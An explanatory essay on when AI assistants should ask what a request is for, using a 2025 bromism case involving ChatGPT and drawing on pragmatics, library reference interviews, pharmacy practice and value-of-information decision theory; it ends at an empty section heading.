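# When an AI assistant should ask what a request is for before answering it

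## The salt-substitute case and the kinds of missing information

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for help with recipes, code, letters and, increasingly, their health. About a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

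People often ask for a substitute, a dose or a method without saying what it is for, usually because they already know. The assistant can then guess, or it can ask a clarifying question, before or alongside its answer, to learn something the request left out. Some clarifying questions are about the meaning of a word, and others are about purpose, or what the user will do with the answer. Every clarifying question takes a little of the user's time and patience, but an assistant that never asks will sometimes give an answer that would have been right for someone else. A widely reported medical case from 2025 shows what may follow, though its details are less settled than they seemed in the headlines.

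### The man who gave up chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old patient who had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He was surprised that everything he could find was about eating less sodium and nothing was about chloride. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

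He then went to an emergency department and told the staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, above the normal range of 98 to 108, and his anion gap (a figure that compares the main positive and negative ions in the blood) was −21, when it is normally above zero. The hospital's chloride test also detects bromide, which explained both results. With help from Poison Control, the doctors diagnosed bromism, which is poisoning caused by a buildup of bromide in the body.

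Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic. A dedicated test later measured his bromide at 1,700 mg/L, against a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3. The European Food Safety Authority's *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (2025) reports levels of 890 to 1,230 mg/L in infants who suffered skin eruptions and other ill effects from a bromide medicine. The man could not tell the doctors about the salt and ChatGPT until he was improving. His psychosis eased as his blood chemistry returned to normal, and he came off the antipsychotic before leaving hospital after three weeks. He was still well two weeks later.

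The case report appeared on 5 August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. Live Science covered it that week in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and the reference list of *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a review in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, gives the same date. A later Live Science retelling, *Diagnostic dilemma*, mistakenly gives the year as 2026.

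### What nobody outside OpenAI can check

The doctors never saw the conversation. They supposed from the timing that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they could never "know with certainty" what he had read. DeVerna and colleagues treat this as typical of harm from chatbots, because only the company that runs the model can see the exchange, whereas a doctor's advice leaves an entry in a chart.

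According to the case report, the man had read that bromide can take the place of chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". That last clause may be a caveat he remembered from ChatGPT's reply, or it may be the doctors' own guess at what the reply had been about, which is how Live Science read it. If he remembered it, ChatGPT had pointed to the distinction between cleaning and eating, and he went ahead anyway. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the reply made that distinction.

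We also don't know what he typed. The doctors wrote that he consulted ChatGPT while considering how to remove chloride from his diet, but he could have had that in mind and still asked only a chemistry question. If he mentioned food, then he had told ChatGPT his purpose, and the reply was bad advice that could have been avoided without a clarifying question. If he didn't, ChatGPT lacked the one fact that mattered, which was that he was asking about his diet.

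Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*, points out that a single case report cannot establish causation and that several factors may have contributed. The psychiatrist Packer (2025), in *Bromine and Bromism*, wonders whether the man had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies, since he distilled his own water. Packer says he did so for fear of contamination, but the case report does not give that motive. These doubts do little to weaken the diagnosis, since the man's bromide level was some 230 times the top of the normal range and he recovered once he stopped taking it, but ChatGPT's role is far less certain.

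### The doctors' own test

Eichenberger and colleagues could not see the man's chat, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. ChatGPT also did not ask why they wanted to know, "as we presume a medical professional would do".

This is close to a context-free answer, meaning one that an assistant gives without knowing the user's purpose or circumstances and without allowing for the different possibilities. The remark about context hints at those possibilities, but a reader who doesn't know that bromide is poisonous learns nothing from it.

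The doctors' test is weak evidence. They did not print the reply or report how many times they asked, and they noted that replies vary with what came earlier in a conversation. The model they used is also now old. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the error. The test does show that a reply like the one the man described was possible.

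The wording of the doctors' question also matters. According to Live Science's later account, they asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet, but the question in the case report doesn't mention diet. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry, but it would have been wrong if the question had mentioned diet, because its purpose would then have been clear.

The doctors thought it "highly unlikely" that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. That seems right, but a doctor can infer most of the question's purpose because a patient is asking it in a clinic. A chemist who heard the same question in a laboratory would probably reply "bromide." In a chat window, the question could come from either setting. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which users should not rely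 on the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and added that the company works to train its products to send people to professionals.

### Three ways for a request to fall short

A request is ambiguous if its wording has two or more plausible meanings. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) draws on a set of test questions that includes "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" More than one sport has an All-Star game, and adding "NBA" before "All-Star game" makes clear which one the user meant. The "cleaning" clause in the case report is also ambiguous, because it could have come from either the man or his doctors.

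An underspecified request has a clear meaning but omits facts that would change the right answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a reasonable flight," which nobody can act on well without knowing the traveller's budget. The paper's definition is stricter and covers only requests that nobody can carry out without the missing information.

An unstated purpose is a use or goal that lies behind a request but that the user did not mention. In an example from *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to drive a screw with a hammer. The person wants to fasten two things together, and a screwdriver would do it better. Online programming forums call this the XY problem, in which people fix on a method and ask for help with it without mentioning the problem it was meant to solve. *XYBench* covers only cases in which the user has a misconception,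 but users without one can also leave their purpose unstated. A cook who asks how many grams are in a cup of flour has a purpose too, but the answer hardly depends on it. An unstated purpose makes a request underspecified only when knowing it would change the answer.

Researchers use these words inconsistently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words as one type of underspecification, while *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) puts incomplete queries under "ambiguity awareness". The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Anyone who knows what the user meant can fix an ambiguous request by rewording it, but rewording can't supply a missing fact about the user's kitchen.

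### Why a clear question can have several right answers

The question "What can replace chloride?" is clear enough here, since chloride is one particular ion and "replace" has its usual meaning. Bromide is a natural answer, and a correct one for a chemist, because bromine sits just below chlorine in the periodic table and the two ions have the same charge and a similar size. But that similarity also makes bromide dangerous for a cook to put in food. It passes through the channels in nerve cells that normally carry chloride, as Live Science explains, and disturbs brain activity.

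Doctors once even recommended the man's substitution. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reports the view of Meredith Clymer, a New York physician, that people with epilepsy could take sodium bromide in place of salt on bread or eggs, because the two taste very similar. Clymer's usual dose was 20 grains three times a day, or nearly 4 grams a day. Bromide salts were later common in over-the-counter remedies, and Eichenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that bromism contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. US regulators removed bromide from such products between 1975 and 1989. "Bromide" has therefore been a good answer to much the same question when the purpose was cleaning, an accepted one when it was treating epilepsy, and a poisonous one when it was seasoning food.

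Pu and colleagues' test of whether a missing detail matters helps to explain why this sort of omission is hard to spot. They delete a detail from a complete task and have AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) attempt what is left several times. If every attempt fails, the detail was critical. If some attempts succeed but the results differ, the agents were guessing. If the agents reliably succeed, they could fill the gap themselves. The researchers made 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks. The missing detail was critical in 146 of them, the agents guessed in 54, and they could fill the gap in 15. These proportions don't apply to everyday requests, because the method favours details that seem both important and hard to guess.

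The other 18 versions are the relevant ones for the salt case. Sometimes a deletion leaves a different task that is complete in itself. For example, deleting the ages from a request to list all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to list all users, which an agent can carry out perfectly. The researchers set such versions aside because an agent that does exactly what it was asked to do has not failed. Similarly, the chloride question without "to put on my food" is still a sound chemistry question, with a correct answer and no visible gap.

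The man wanted something to eat in place of salt, and his further purpose may have been to avoid chloride, which he thought was bad for him. But the body needs chloride to maintain blood volume and blood pressure. If ChatGPT had asked what the substitute was for and he had answered "my diet", a useful reply would have had to address his plan to avoid chloride as well as the choice of substitute.

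### What the assistant can do

Faced with the bare question about chloride, an assistant has roughly six options.

- It can answer, naming bromide and leaving it there.
- It can answer with a warning, naming bromide and adding that it is poisonous to eat regularly.
- It can give a conditional answer, which sets out what to do for each likely purpose (one thing for cleaning, another for cooking) so that the user picks the one that applies.
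- It can state an assumption, with a sentence such as "I take it this is for a chemical process", so that the user can correct a wrong guess.
- It can ask what the substitute is for.
- It can decline to answer.

Published schemes classify replies differently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write research reports, has three classes: the agent asked a question before or instead of answering in full, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The reply the doctors got from ChatGPT 3.5 fits none of these well, because it acknowledged that context matters but made no assumption and asked no question. *It Depends* (2025) has a class for hedging that includes both a vague "might be" and a precise "if you meant X". Only the second is a conditional answer, and the difference matters a lot to a reader who has to choose. *Reasoning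 about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) similarly distinguishes a list of possible answers from a list that pairs each answer with its interpretation. "Bromide, iodide or sulphate" is a list of the first kind and would not have helped the man.

Real replies often combine these options, for instance by giving a conditional answer and ending with a question. An assistant may ask "what is this for?" to give a better answer, as the doctors presumed a medical professional would, or to decide whether to refuse. In the second case it is screening the user, who then has a reason to be careful when answering.

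## How people work out the purpose behind a question

People usually don't say why they are asking a question, and the other person works it out. Philosophers of language explained how in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists soon wrote a working program based on their explanation. Librarians and pharmacy staff meet strangers whose purposes are harder to guess, so they learned to ask what the question is for.

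### From words to intentions

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) observed that a conversation normally has some purpose or direction that both people accept. His cooperative principle is that each person should contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Grice broke the principle down into maxims: give as much information as the other person needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He thought practical work followed similar rules. For example, a cook who needs sugar for a cake expects a helper to pass sugar, not salt or a book.

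Listeners rely on these maxims to fill in what a speaker leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives an example of his in which a driver mentions being low on gas and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, even though the reply doesn't say so. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

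Grice's cooperative principle explains how a listener can tell what a speaker means. It doesn't require the listener to care whether the speaker's plan is a good one. Davies (2000) argues that Grice's subject was rationality, but that people who borrow the principle for linguistics often take it to be about helpfulness, as the word "cooperative" can suggest. Grice's example of two people mending a car supports Davies's reading, since he allows that each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded.

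Users apply the same reasoning to an assistant's replies. Suppose someone planning dinner asks what can replace chloride, and the assistant replies "bromide". He will naturally assume the reply is about dinner, just as the driver assumed the station was open, even if the assistant never considered food. An answer given without knowing the context can therefore imply a recommendation that the assistant had no grounds to make.

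Grice's account covers what a remark implies, and in 1975 another philosopher, John Searle, explained how a remark can do a different job from the one its grammar suggests. "Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically a question about someone's abilities, but at a dinner table it is a request. Searle called this an indirect speech act. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asking, promising or warning. His explanation starts from the conditions for a sincere request, such as that the hearer is able to do the thing and the speaker wants it done. A speaker can make the request indirectly by asking about the first condition ("Can you pass the salt?") or asserting the second ("I want the salt"). The hearer notices that the literal question has an obvious answer and looks for a further point.

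Some linguists proposed fixed rules that tied each such phrasing to a request. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), objected that these rules did not cover sentences such as "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt", which can also be a request for salt. More rules could be added to cover them, but Perrault and Allen thought it better to explain all the cases by one general ability, recognising another person's plan.

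### The clerk at the railway station

In plan recognition, the listener treats a question as one step in the speaker's plan. The listener reasons backwards from that step to the goal, then looks ahead for obstacles, meaning things the speaker can't easily achieve without help. Perrault, Allen and Cohen took most of their examples in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978) from an information clerk at a railway station, whose job is to help people board and meet trains.

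A year later, Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* set out what the clerk has to infer when a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?"

1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who ask whether something is so often want it to be so. The traveller therefore probably wants the clerk to know the time.
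3. Knowing the time is what would enable the clerk to tell somebody. So the traveller probably wants the clerk to tell.
4. The effect of telling is that the traveller knows. So the traveller wants to know when the train leaves.

The clerk replies, "Yes, at 3:15", which deals with both the literal question and the goal behind it.

None of these steps is certain. A person who asks whether something is true may be hoping that it is false, and a parent leaving a child at the station may ask the child the same question and want only a yes or no. The theory therefore uses rules of thumb to rate the possible interpretations. One rule lowers the rating of any interpretation in which the speaker is trying to bring about something he already believes is true. A traveller who is sure that the clerk knows the timetable has no use for the literal answer, so he must be asking for another purpose.

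Allen and Perrault also distinguished what a speaker intends the listener to infer from what the listener infers only to be helpful. If the traveller meant the question as a request for the time, a clerk who can't give it should explain why. If the traveller wanted only a yes or no, the clerk doesn't need to say more, and adding the time is a favour. Similarly, an assistant that responds to an unstated purpose may be doing what the user intended or volunteering something the user never had in mind.

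The clerk's most useful inferences are about needs the traveller hasn't stated. When a traveller asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, the clerk in the 1978 paper says "At 6:15 at Gate 7". The traveller didn't ask for the gate but needs it to board. The clerk can infer the purpose even from a fragment such as "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The clerk assumes that people come to the station either to board a train or to meet one. The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and this traveller wants to board it. The traveller evidently knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk says "Gate 8".

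Perrault and colleagues give another example similar to the salt case. Someone asks where the nearest service station is, and it is two blocks east but closed. Answering only "Two blocks east" would be true but misleading, because the person presumably wants to use the station. A helpful reply is "It's closed". Answering "Bromide" to someone who is planning a meal also leaves out the obstacle that would ruin the plan.

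Sometimes the clerk can't settle on a plan. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from a passenger going to Windsor or from someone meeting a train from there, and the two need different times. The clerk then stops inferring and adopts a new goal of finding out which the person wants. He asks, "The train to Windsor?" This is a question about purpose, though it sounds like a check on the wording. Because the clerk names one of the two likely purposes, the person can answer yes or no without having to give reasons.

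Allen built a program that played the clerk and took in simple English sentences. Perrault and Allen reported that it could handle all the examples in their 1980 paper. But the clerk had only two goals to choose between, and the researchers considered only conversations in which both people were working towards the same goal. The chloride question could come from a cook, a chemist, a cleaner or a student revising for an exam, and a chat assistant has no short list of purposes that covers everyone who might type it.

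People don't seem to keep a list of possible purposes in mind. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes experiments in which volunteers read a sequence of someone's actions and paused at intervals to summarise what the person was trying to do. They usually offered a single guess, even when the evidence fitted several, and kept it vague if they lacked details ("John is getting something to eat"). When a later action contradicted the guess, they replaced it. This is an efficient way to understand someone as long as more evidence keeps arriving. It is riskier for an assistant whose user may read one reply and leave, because the user could act on a wrong guess for a long time, as the man with bromism did when he used his salt substitute for three months.

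### Why librarians ask about use

Librarians use a conversation called the reference interview to find out what a reader needs. The best-known account of why they need one is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), which distinguishes four levels of an information need. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head. The formalised need is a clear statement of the question. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it, recast to suit what they think the library can deliver.

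By the time a reader reaches the desk, the question has already changed several times, and a skilled librarian works back with the reader towards the earlier levels. If the man in the bromism case did type only "What can replace chloride?", his question fits this pattern, since it mentioned neither his worry about salt nor his diet.

Taylor listed five kinds of information that librarians seek: the subject, the reader's motive and objective, the reader's background, how the request fits the way the library organises its files, and what sort of answer the reader will accept. He called the motive "probably the most critical". One reader asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* but needed material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the search ended up being about rat repellents. Both requests were clearly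 worded, but in another of Taylor's cases a librarian had to go through several kinds of electrical terminal to find out which one a reader meant by "contact terminals".

Taylor noticed that readers often can't define what they want but can talk about why they need it. This is a strong argument for asking about purpose. Readers usually know what they are trying to do, but to be more specific they would need the knowledge they came to the library to get.

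Librarians are often advised not to ask "Why do you want to know?", according to *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997). "Why" is ambiguous, and library users may give an unhelpful or even hostile reply. They could easily hear the question as a demand to justify their request. Dewdney and Michell suggest either putting the question in context or using a technique called neutral questioning.

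Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral Questioning*, recommend asking about three things: the situation that led to the question, the gap in what the person knows, and how they expect to use the answer. A librarian might ask "How are you hoping to use this information?", an example from online chats between librarians and library users in Radford and Connaway's *Are We Getting Warmer?* (2007). This lets the librarian ask about the purpose without suggesting that the person needs a good one. Because the question is open, the librarian also doesn't have to guess the possible answers in advance. Dewdney's doctoral research found that librarians who used the technique were better at finding useful information for library users, though she had helped to develop it.

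### Fixed questions at the pharmacy counter

Pharmacy staff have less time than Taylor's librarians and more reason to worry about a wrong guess. In Britain many of them learn a standard list of questions to ask before selling a medicine without a prescription. Its initials spell WWHAM:

- Who is the medicine for?
- What are the symptoms?
- How long have they lasted?
- What action has the person already taken?
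- What other medication is the person taking?

The main advantage of a fixed list of questions is that it doesn't depend on anybody noticing that something is missing. A customer who asks for a medicine by name gives no sign that it is for a baby, or that it will interact with another drug. But a fixed list works only where purposes are much alike. Nearly everyone who buys cough medicine intends for somebody to take it, so the same few facts matter each time. No single set of five questions would suit recipes, tax forms and computer code equally well.

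Asking also doesn't guarantee that the relevant fact comes out. The bromism patient at first told hospital staff that he took no medicines or supplements. He may have been hiding the bromide, or he may have thought of it as salt. Asking about his meals might have revealed more.

### The XY problem and the complaint against it

Programmers' forums have a version of Taylor's compromised need called the XY problem, in which a person wants to achieve X but asks about Y, the method he has in mind. In a stock example, someone asks how to extract the last three characters of a file name when he wants the file's extension. Some extensions are longer or shorter than three characters, so a correct answer to his question would give him a program that sometimes fails. Experienced members therefore ask what he is trying to achieve.

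Many people who ask questions on forums are infuriated when an expert withholds the answer until he hears their "real" goal, and they have a point. The expert is assuming that they have misunderstood their own problem, and he makes them justify the question before he will answer it. They may have already considered the obvious method and ruled it out because of an employer's rules or an old system they can't change. Someone who asks how to get the last three characters of a filename may have only files with three-letter extensions, or may simply want to learn how to cut up a piece of text.

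One librarian Taylor interviewed recommended "eternal suspicion" that what people ask for is probably not what they need. Taylor says that a librarian who doesn't ask about motive is assuming that the reader knows what he wants, knows more than the librarian and understands how to search. He doubts that any of these assumptions is wholly true, but the opposite assumptions can be wrong too. The expert usually knows more about methods, while the person asking knows more about his own circumstances, and either may know the fact that determines the right answer.

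Perrault and Allen's shop example shows how easily a helper can do more than the person wanted. A customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has correctly inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them, but the customer may have wanted to choose them himself. The railway clerk's "Yes, at 3:15" avoids this problem because it answers both the question the traveller asked and the one he probably had in mind.

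### Would a professional have asked?

The doctors in the bromism case presumed that a medical professional would have asked why someone wanted to replace chloride. Most of the librarians Taylor interviewed felt strongly that such questions were critical, but it is harder to say how often professionals ask them.

Taylor's evidence can't settle that. He recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes in which librarians described their own habits, and he wrote that there were no quantitative data on the process. He also chose librarians who served specialists with demanding questions, and left out public and academic libraries partly because they had too few staff to do as much for each reader. Those busier libraries are probably a better comparison for a chat assistant that answers anyone.

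Transcripts are better evidence than recollections because they record what librarians did. Radford and Connaway's scheme for classifying chats has one label for conversations with no clarification and another for those that needed none, such as a request for a particular court form. Without that distinction, a count of librarians who neglected to clarify would unfairly include one who simply gave the opening hours. The scheme defines the categories but gives no rates.

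The most direct test uses simulated patients, also known as mystery shoppers. An actor makes the same request at many pharmacies or reference desks and records what the staff ask. To test the doctors' presumption, the actor would have to ask something like the chloride question, because a pharmacist who runs through the WWHAM checklist before selling a cough medicine might still answer an idle-sounding chemistry question right away. How often staff ask questions before selling medicines would therefore be only a rough guide, and the presumption is safer as a statement of what professionals ought to do than as a prediction of what they will do.

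### What a typed question leaves out

Blaylock imagines someone asking a robot "Do you have a watch?" in three settings. In the first, the speaker has just glanced at his bare wrist, and the robot should tell him the time. In the second, he has been arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear, and the robot should answer "Yes, it's a Rolex". In the third, he is trapped with the robot in a burning room and wants parts for an escape device, so a plain "Yes" is best. The robot could not choose between these answers from the words alone.

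A chat assistant can do much of what a railway clerk does to work out why someone is asking a question. It can consider what people who ask such a question usually want, check whether the obvious answer would leave them stuck, and ask if two likely purposes call for different answers. But when someone types a question about chloride, the assistant can't see whether they are wearing a lab coat or carrying a shopping basket, or hear whether they sound worried or just curious.

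Librarians who answer questions by online chat also lack these clues, so they ask questions instead. Radford and Connaway's examples include "Are you at uni?" and "Is this for a school project?", which a librarian at a desk could often answer by looking. Other examples are closer to stated assumptions, such as "it sounds like you want to protest the election results", which the user can correct. Even a well-chosen question may fail if the user is asking for someone else. One person in the transcripts wanted information from a media directory for a politics professor, and someone in that position may not know what the information is for.

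Shared history is harder to replace. Taylor found that people who know a librarian well and accept him as a colleague start talking earlier, while the problem is still half-formed. With a stranger, they tend to open with the compromised question, which they have already trimmed to what they think the system can supply. An assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations may recover some of a colleague's advantage, but a new user who treats it like a search engine has probably trimmed the question before typing it.

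## When a question is worth its cost

If an assistant that can't tell a cook from a chemist asked every user what the answer is for, most of them would gain nothing from it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a rule for when to ask. The rule is based on the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard developed in *Information Value Theory* (1966). As they understood it, the value of information is what a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn something before choosing. For an assistant, it is how much the user's reply to a question can be expected to improve the answer. The assistant should ask if that improvement is worth more than the trouble of being asked.

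### The rule, step by step

The assistant starts with a list of possible purposes and a probability for each. For every answer it might give, it also needs a figure for how bad that answer would be under each purpose, which is called the loss. Naming bromide has no loss if the user is revising for a chemistry exam and a large one if the user is about to season dinner. To get the expected loss of an answer, the assistant multiplies each loss by the probability of that purpose and adds up the results:

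expected loss of an answer = Σ (probability of purpose × loss from the answer under that purpose)

Without asking, the assistant can do no better than give the answer with the lowest expected loss. If it asks, each possible reply would change the probabilities, and it would then choose whichever answer had the lowest expected loss. The average of those lowest losses, weighted by how likely each reply is, is the expected loss after asking. The value of information is the difference between the two:

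value of information = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the reply

The assistant should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its loss by more than the question costs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of benefits instead of losses. At each turn, the paper's assistant asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, then updates its probabilities. It answers the request once no remaining question is worth asking.

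It follows that a question is worthless if every reply would lead to the same answer. Also, if replying took users no time or effort, a question could never make a perfect reasoner's answer worse, because the reasoner could always ignore the reply. But replying takes time and effort, and language models are not perfect reasoners.

### The salt question with invented numbers

Suppose a user types only "What can replace chloride?" All the numbers in this example are invented, and one unit is the effort it takes a user to read and answer one question.

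Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the user has food in mind, a 0.01 chance that such a user acts on a bare list of substitutes, and a harm of 1,000 if they do. A bare list that includes bromide then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2. Asking about purpose adds a loss of 1 and, if the user answers truthfully, removes the harm. Warning that bromide is poisonous to eat adds a loss of only 0.1 for each reader, but some people will ignore the warning.

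| Reply | Cost to every user | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Question about purpose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| List with a warning that removes 90% of the harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| List with a warning that removes 20% of the harm | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Asking is better than giving the bare list, because one in every 500 people who send the request would come to harm, and the loss from questioning all 500 is half the loss from that harm. The effective warning is better still. It leaves an expected loss of only 0.3, so even a perfect reply to a question could save at most 0.3, while asking adds a loss of 1. If the warning removes only 20% of the harm, asking is better than warning. The two are equally good when the warning removes 55%.

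To decide whether a question is worth asking, the assistant should compare it with the best reply it could give without asking. Comparing the question only with the bare list makes it look better than it is.

The result changes easily with the inputs. If answering a question takes 30 seconds, a harm of 1,000 is equivalent to about eight hours of answering questions, and most people would put up with much more than that to avoid psychosis and three weeks in hospital. If the harm is 10,000, the effective warning has a total of 2.1 and asking the question is better. But perhaps only one dietary user in 10,000 would act on a bare list. With the original harm, the bare list would then have a total of 0.02, which is less than the trouble of reading a warning, and the assistant should just answer.

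Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. A company can count how many people ask about chloride, but not how many of them have food in mind and don't mention it. Case reports describe people who acted on an answer and came to harm, but they don't show how many others read a similar answer and ignored it. The effect of a warning is easier to study, because researchers can show people replies with and without one. But people may read a warning and go ahead anyway, as the bromism patient may have done.

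How much a question burdens the user is also uncertain. Researchers have measured some of this burden, but Dong and colleagues, who simply assign the same fixed burden to every question, call modelling it accurately a major open research challenge. They also point out that clarifying questions can draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. Measuring how many seconds a question takes doesn't capture this.

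Some users also don't answer truthfully or fully. In the example, asking is better than giving the bare list only if more than half of the people who would otherwise be harmed reveal that they are asking about food.

### When software should interrupt

Designers of office software faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a draft appointment.

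Horvitz first considered the choice between acting and doing nothing. There are four outcomes, since the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The expected benefit of acting is

p × (benefit of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (benefit of acting when the user doesn't),

where p is the probability that the user wants help. The expected benefit of doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the program should act once p is past the point where the lines cross. If an unwanted calendar is a quarter as bad as a wanted one is good, for example, the lines cross at one in five.

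Asking is a third option, besides acting and doing nothing. It is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than simply doing what the user wanted, so it is often the best choice when the assistant is moderately confident that the user wants the action. LookOut had two thresholds for this confidence. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

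The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted interruption is worse for someone deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. It can act when it is less sure if the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come. LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose. Horvitz preferred this to a precise guess that the user would have to undo.

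LookOut had only one goal to guess at, and if it guessed wrong, the user at worst had to close a calendar. A chat assistant gets requests with very different stakes, and a threshold that suits one may lead to too few or too many questions for another. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games. In one, a model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1 point. In the other, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct guess was worth 10. The penalty for each question was the same in both games. The researchers' assistant, which calculated the value of information, kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an assistant with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

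Across four kinds of task, the value-of-information assistant matched or beat the best of the tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model and a penalty of 0.2 points per question, it scored −0.96 in the combined games, where asking nothing would have scored 0. The rule is meant to prevent this, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is a problem because the rule matters most when the stakes are high.

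### Questions that teach but don't help

Many systems instead use expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956. It is how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, whether or not the assistant's answer would change. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit, and two unequally likely ones amount to less.

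Suppose the assistant in the salt example also doesn't know whether the user wants the substitute for this week or next, and thinks the two equally likely. Asking which week would remove one bit of uncertainty. Asking whether the substitute is for food would remove only about 0.72 bits, because the assistant already puts the probability of food at 0.2. An assistant that maximised information gain would therefore ask about the week. But the value of that information is zero, because bromide is as good or as bad next week as this week, so the reply wouldn't change the assistant's answer.

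*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this distinction. In its 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, a real or simulated person knows facts that the AI agent doesn't. Because the tasks are mathematical problems, a solver can calculate how much each fact matters. Many of the facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's deadline to be back by 10:00 affects the plan, but vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 does not.

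The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, they learned both at about the same rate. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

Another of the tasks shows that a fact can affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a recipe for blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup makes the profit lower than the factory's records indicate but does not change the best blend, so asking about it would not increase the profit. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it does change the best blend.

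A practical advantage of information gain is that nobody has to quantify the harm from a wrong answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. The agent handled simulated customer requests for a shop or an airline, and the small model could step in after each action. During training, its reward for a question was how much the reply raised the estimated probability of the customer's true goal. The reward for staying silent was zero, so asking was worse than staying silent if the reply made the true goal seem less probable.

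Averaged over five agents, the trained model raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model several times larger asked about twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. In a separate trial, success rose with the number of questions allowed, then levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues think the extra conversation distracted the agent, so more information can hurt an actual model, though not a perfect reasoner.

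These gains are modest, and the airline test had only 50 tasks. But they show that information gain can work when the goal is little more than a list of things the agent must get right, because nearly everything the agent learns is then useful. The measure is less suited to the salt question because it gives no extra weight to the unlikely purpose that would make the answer dangerous.

### How REVOIR decides

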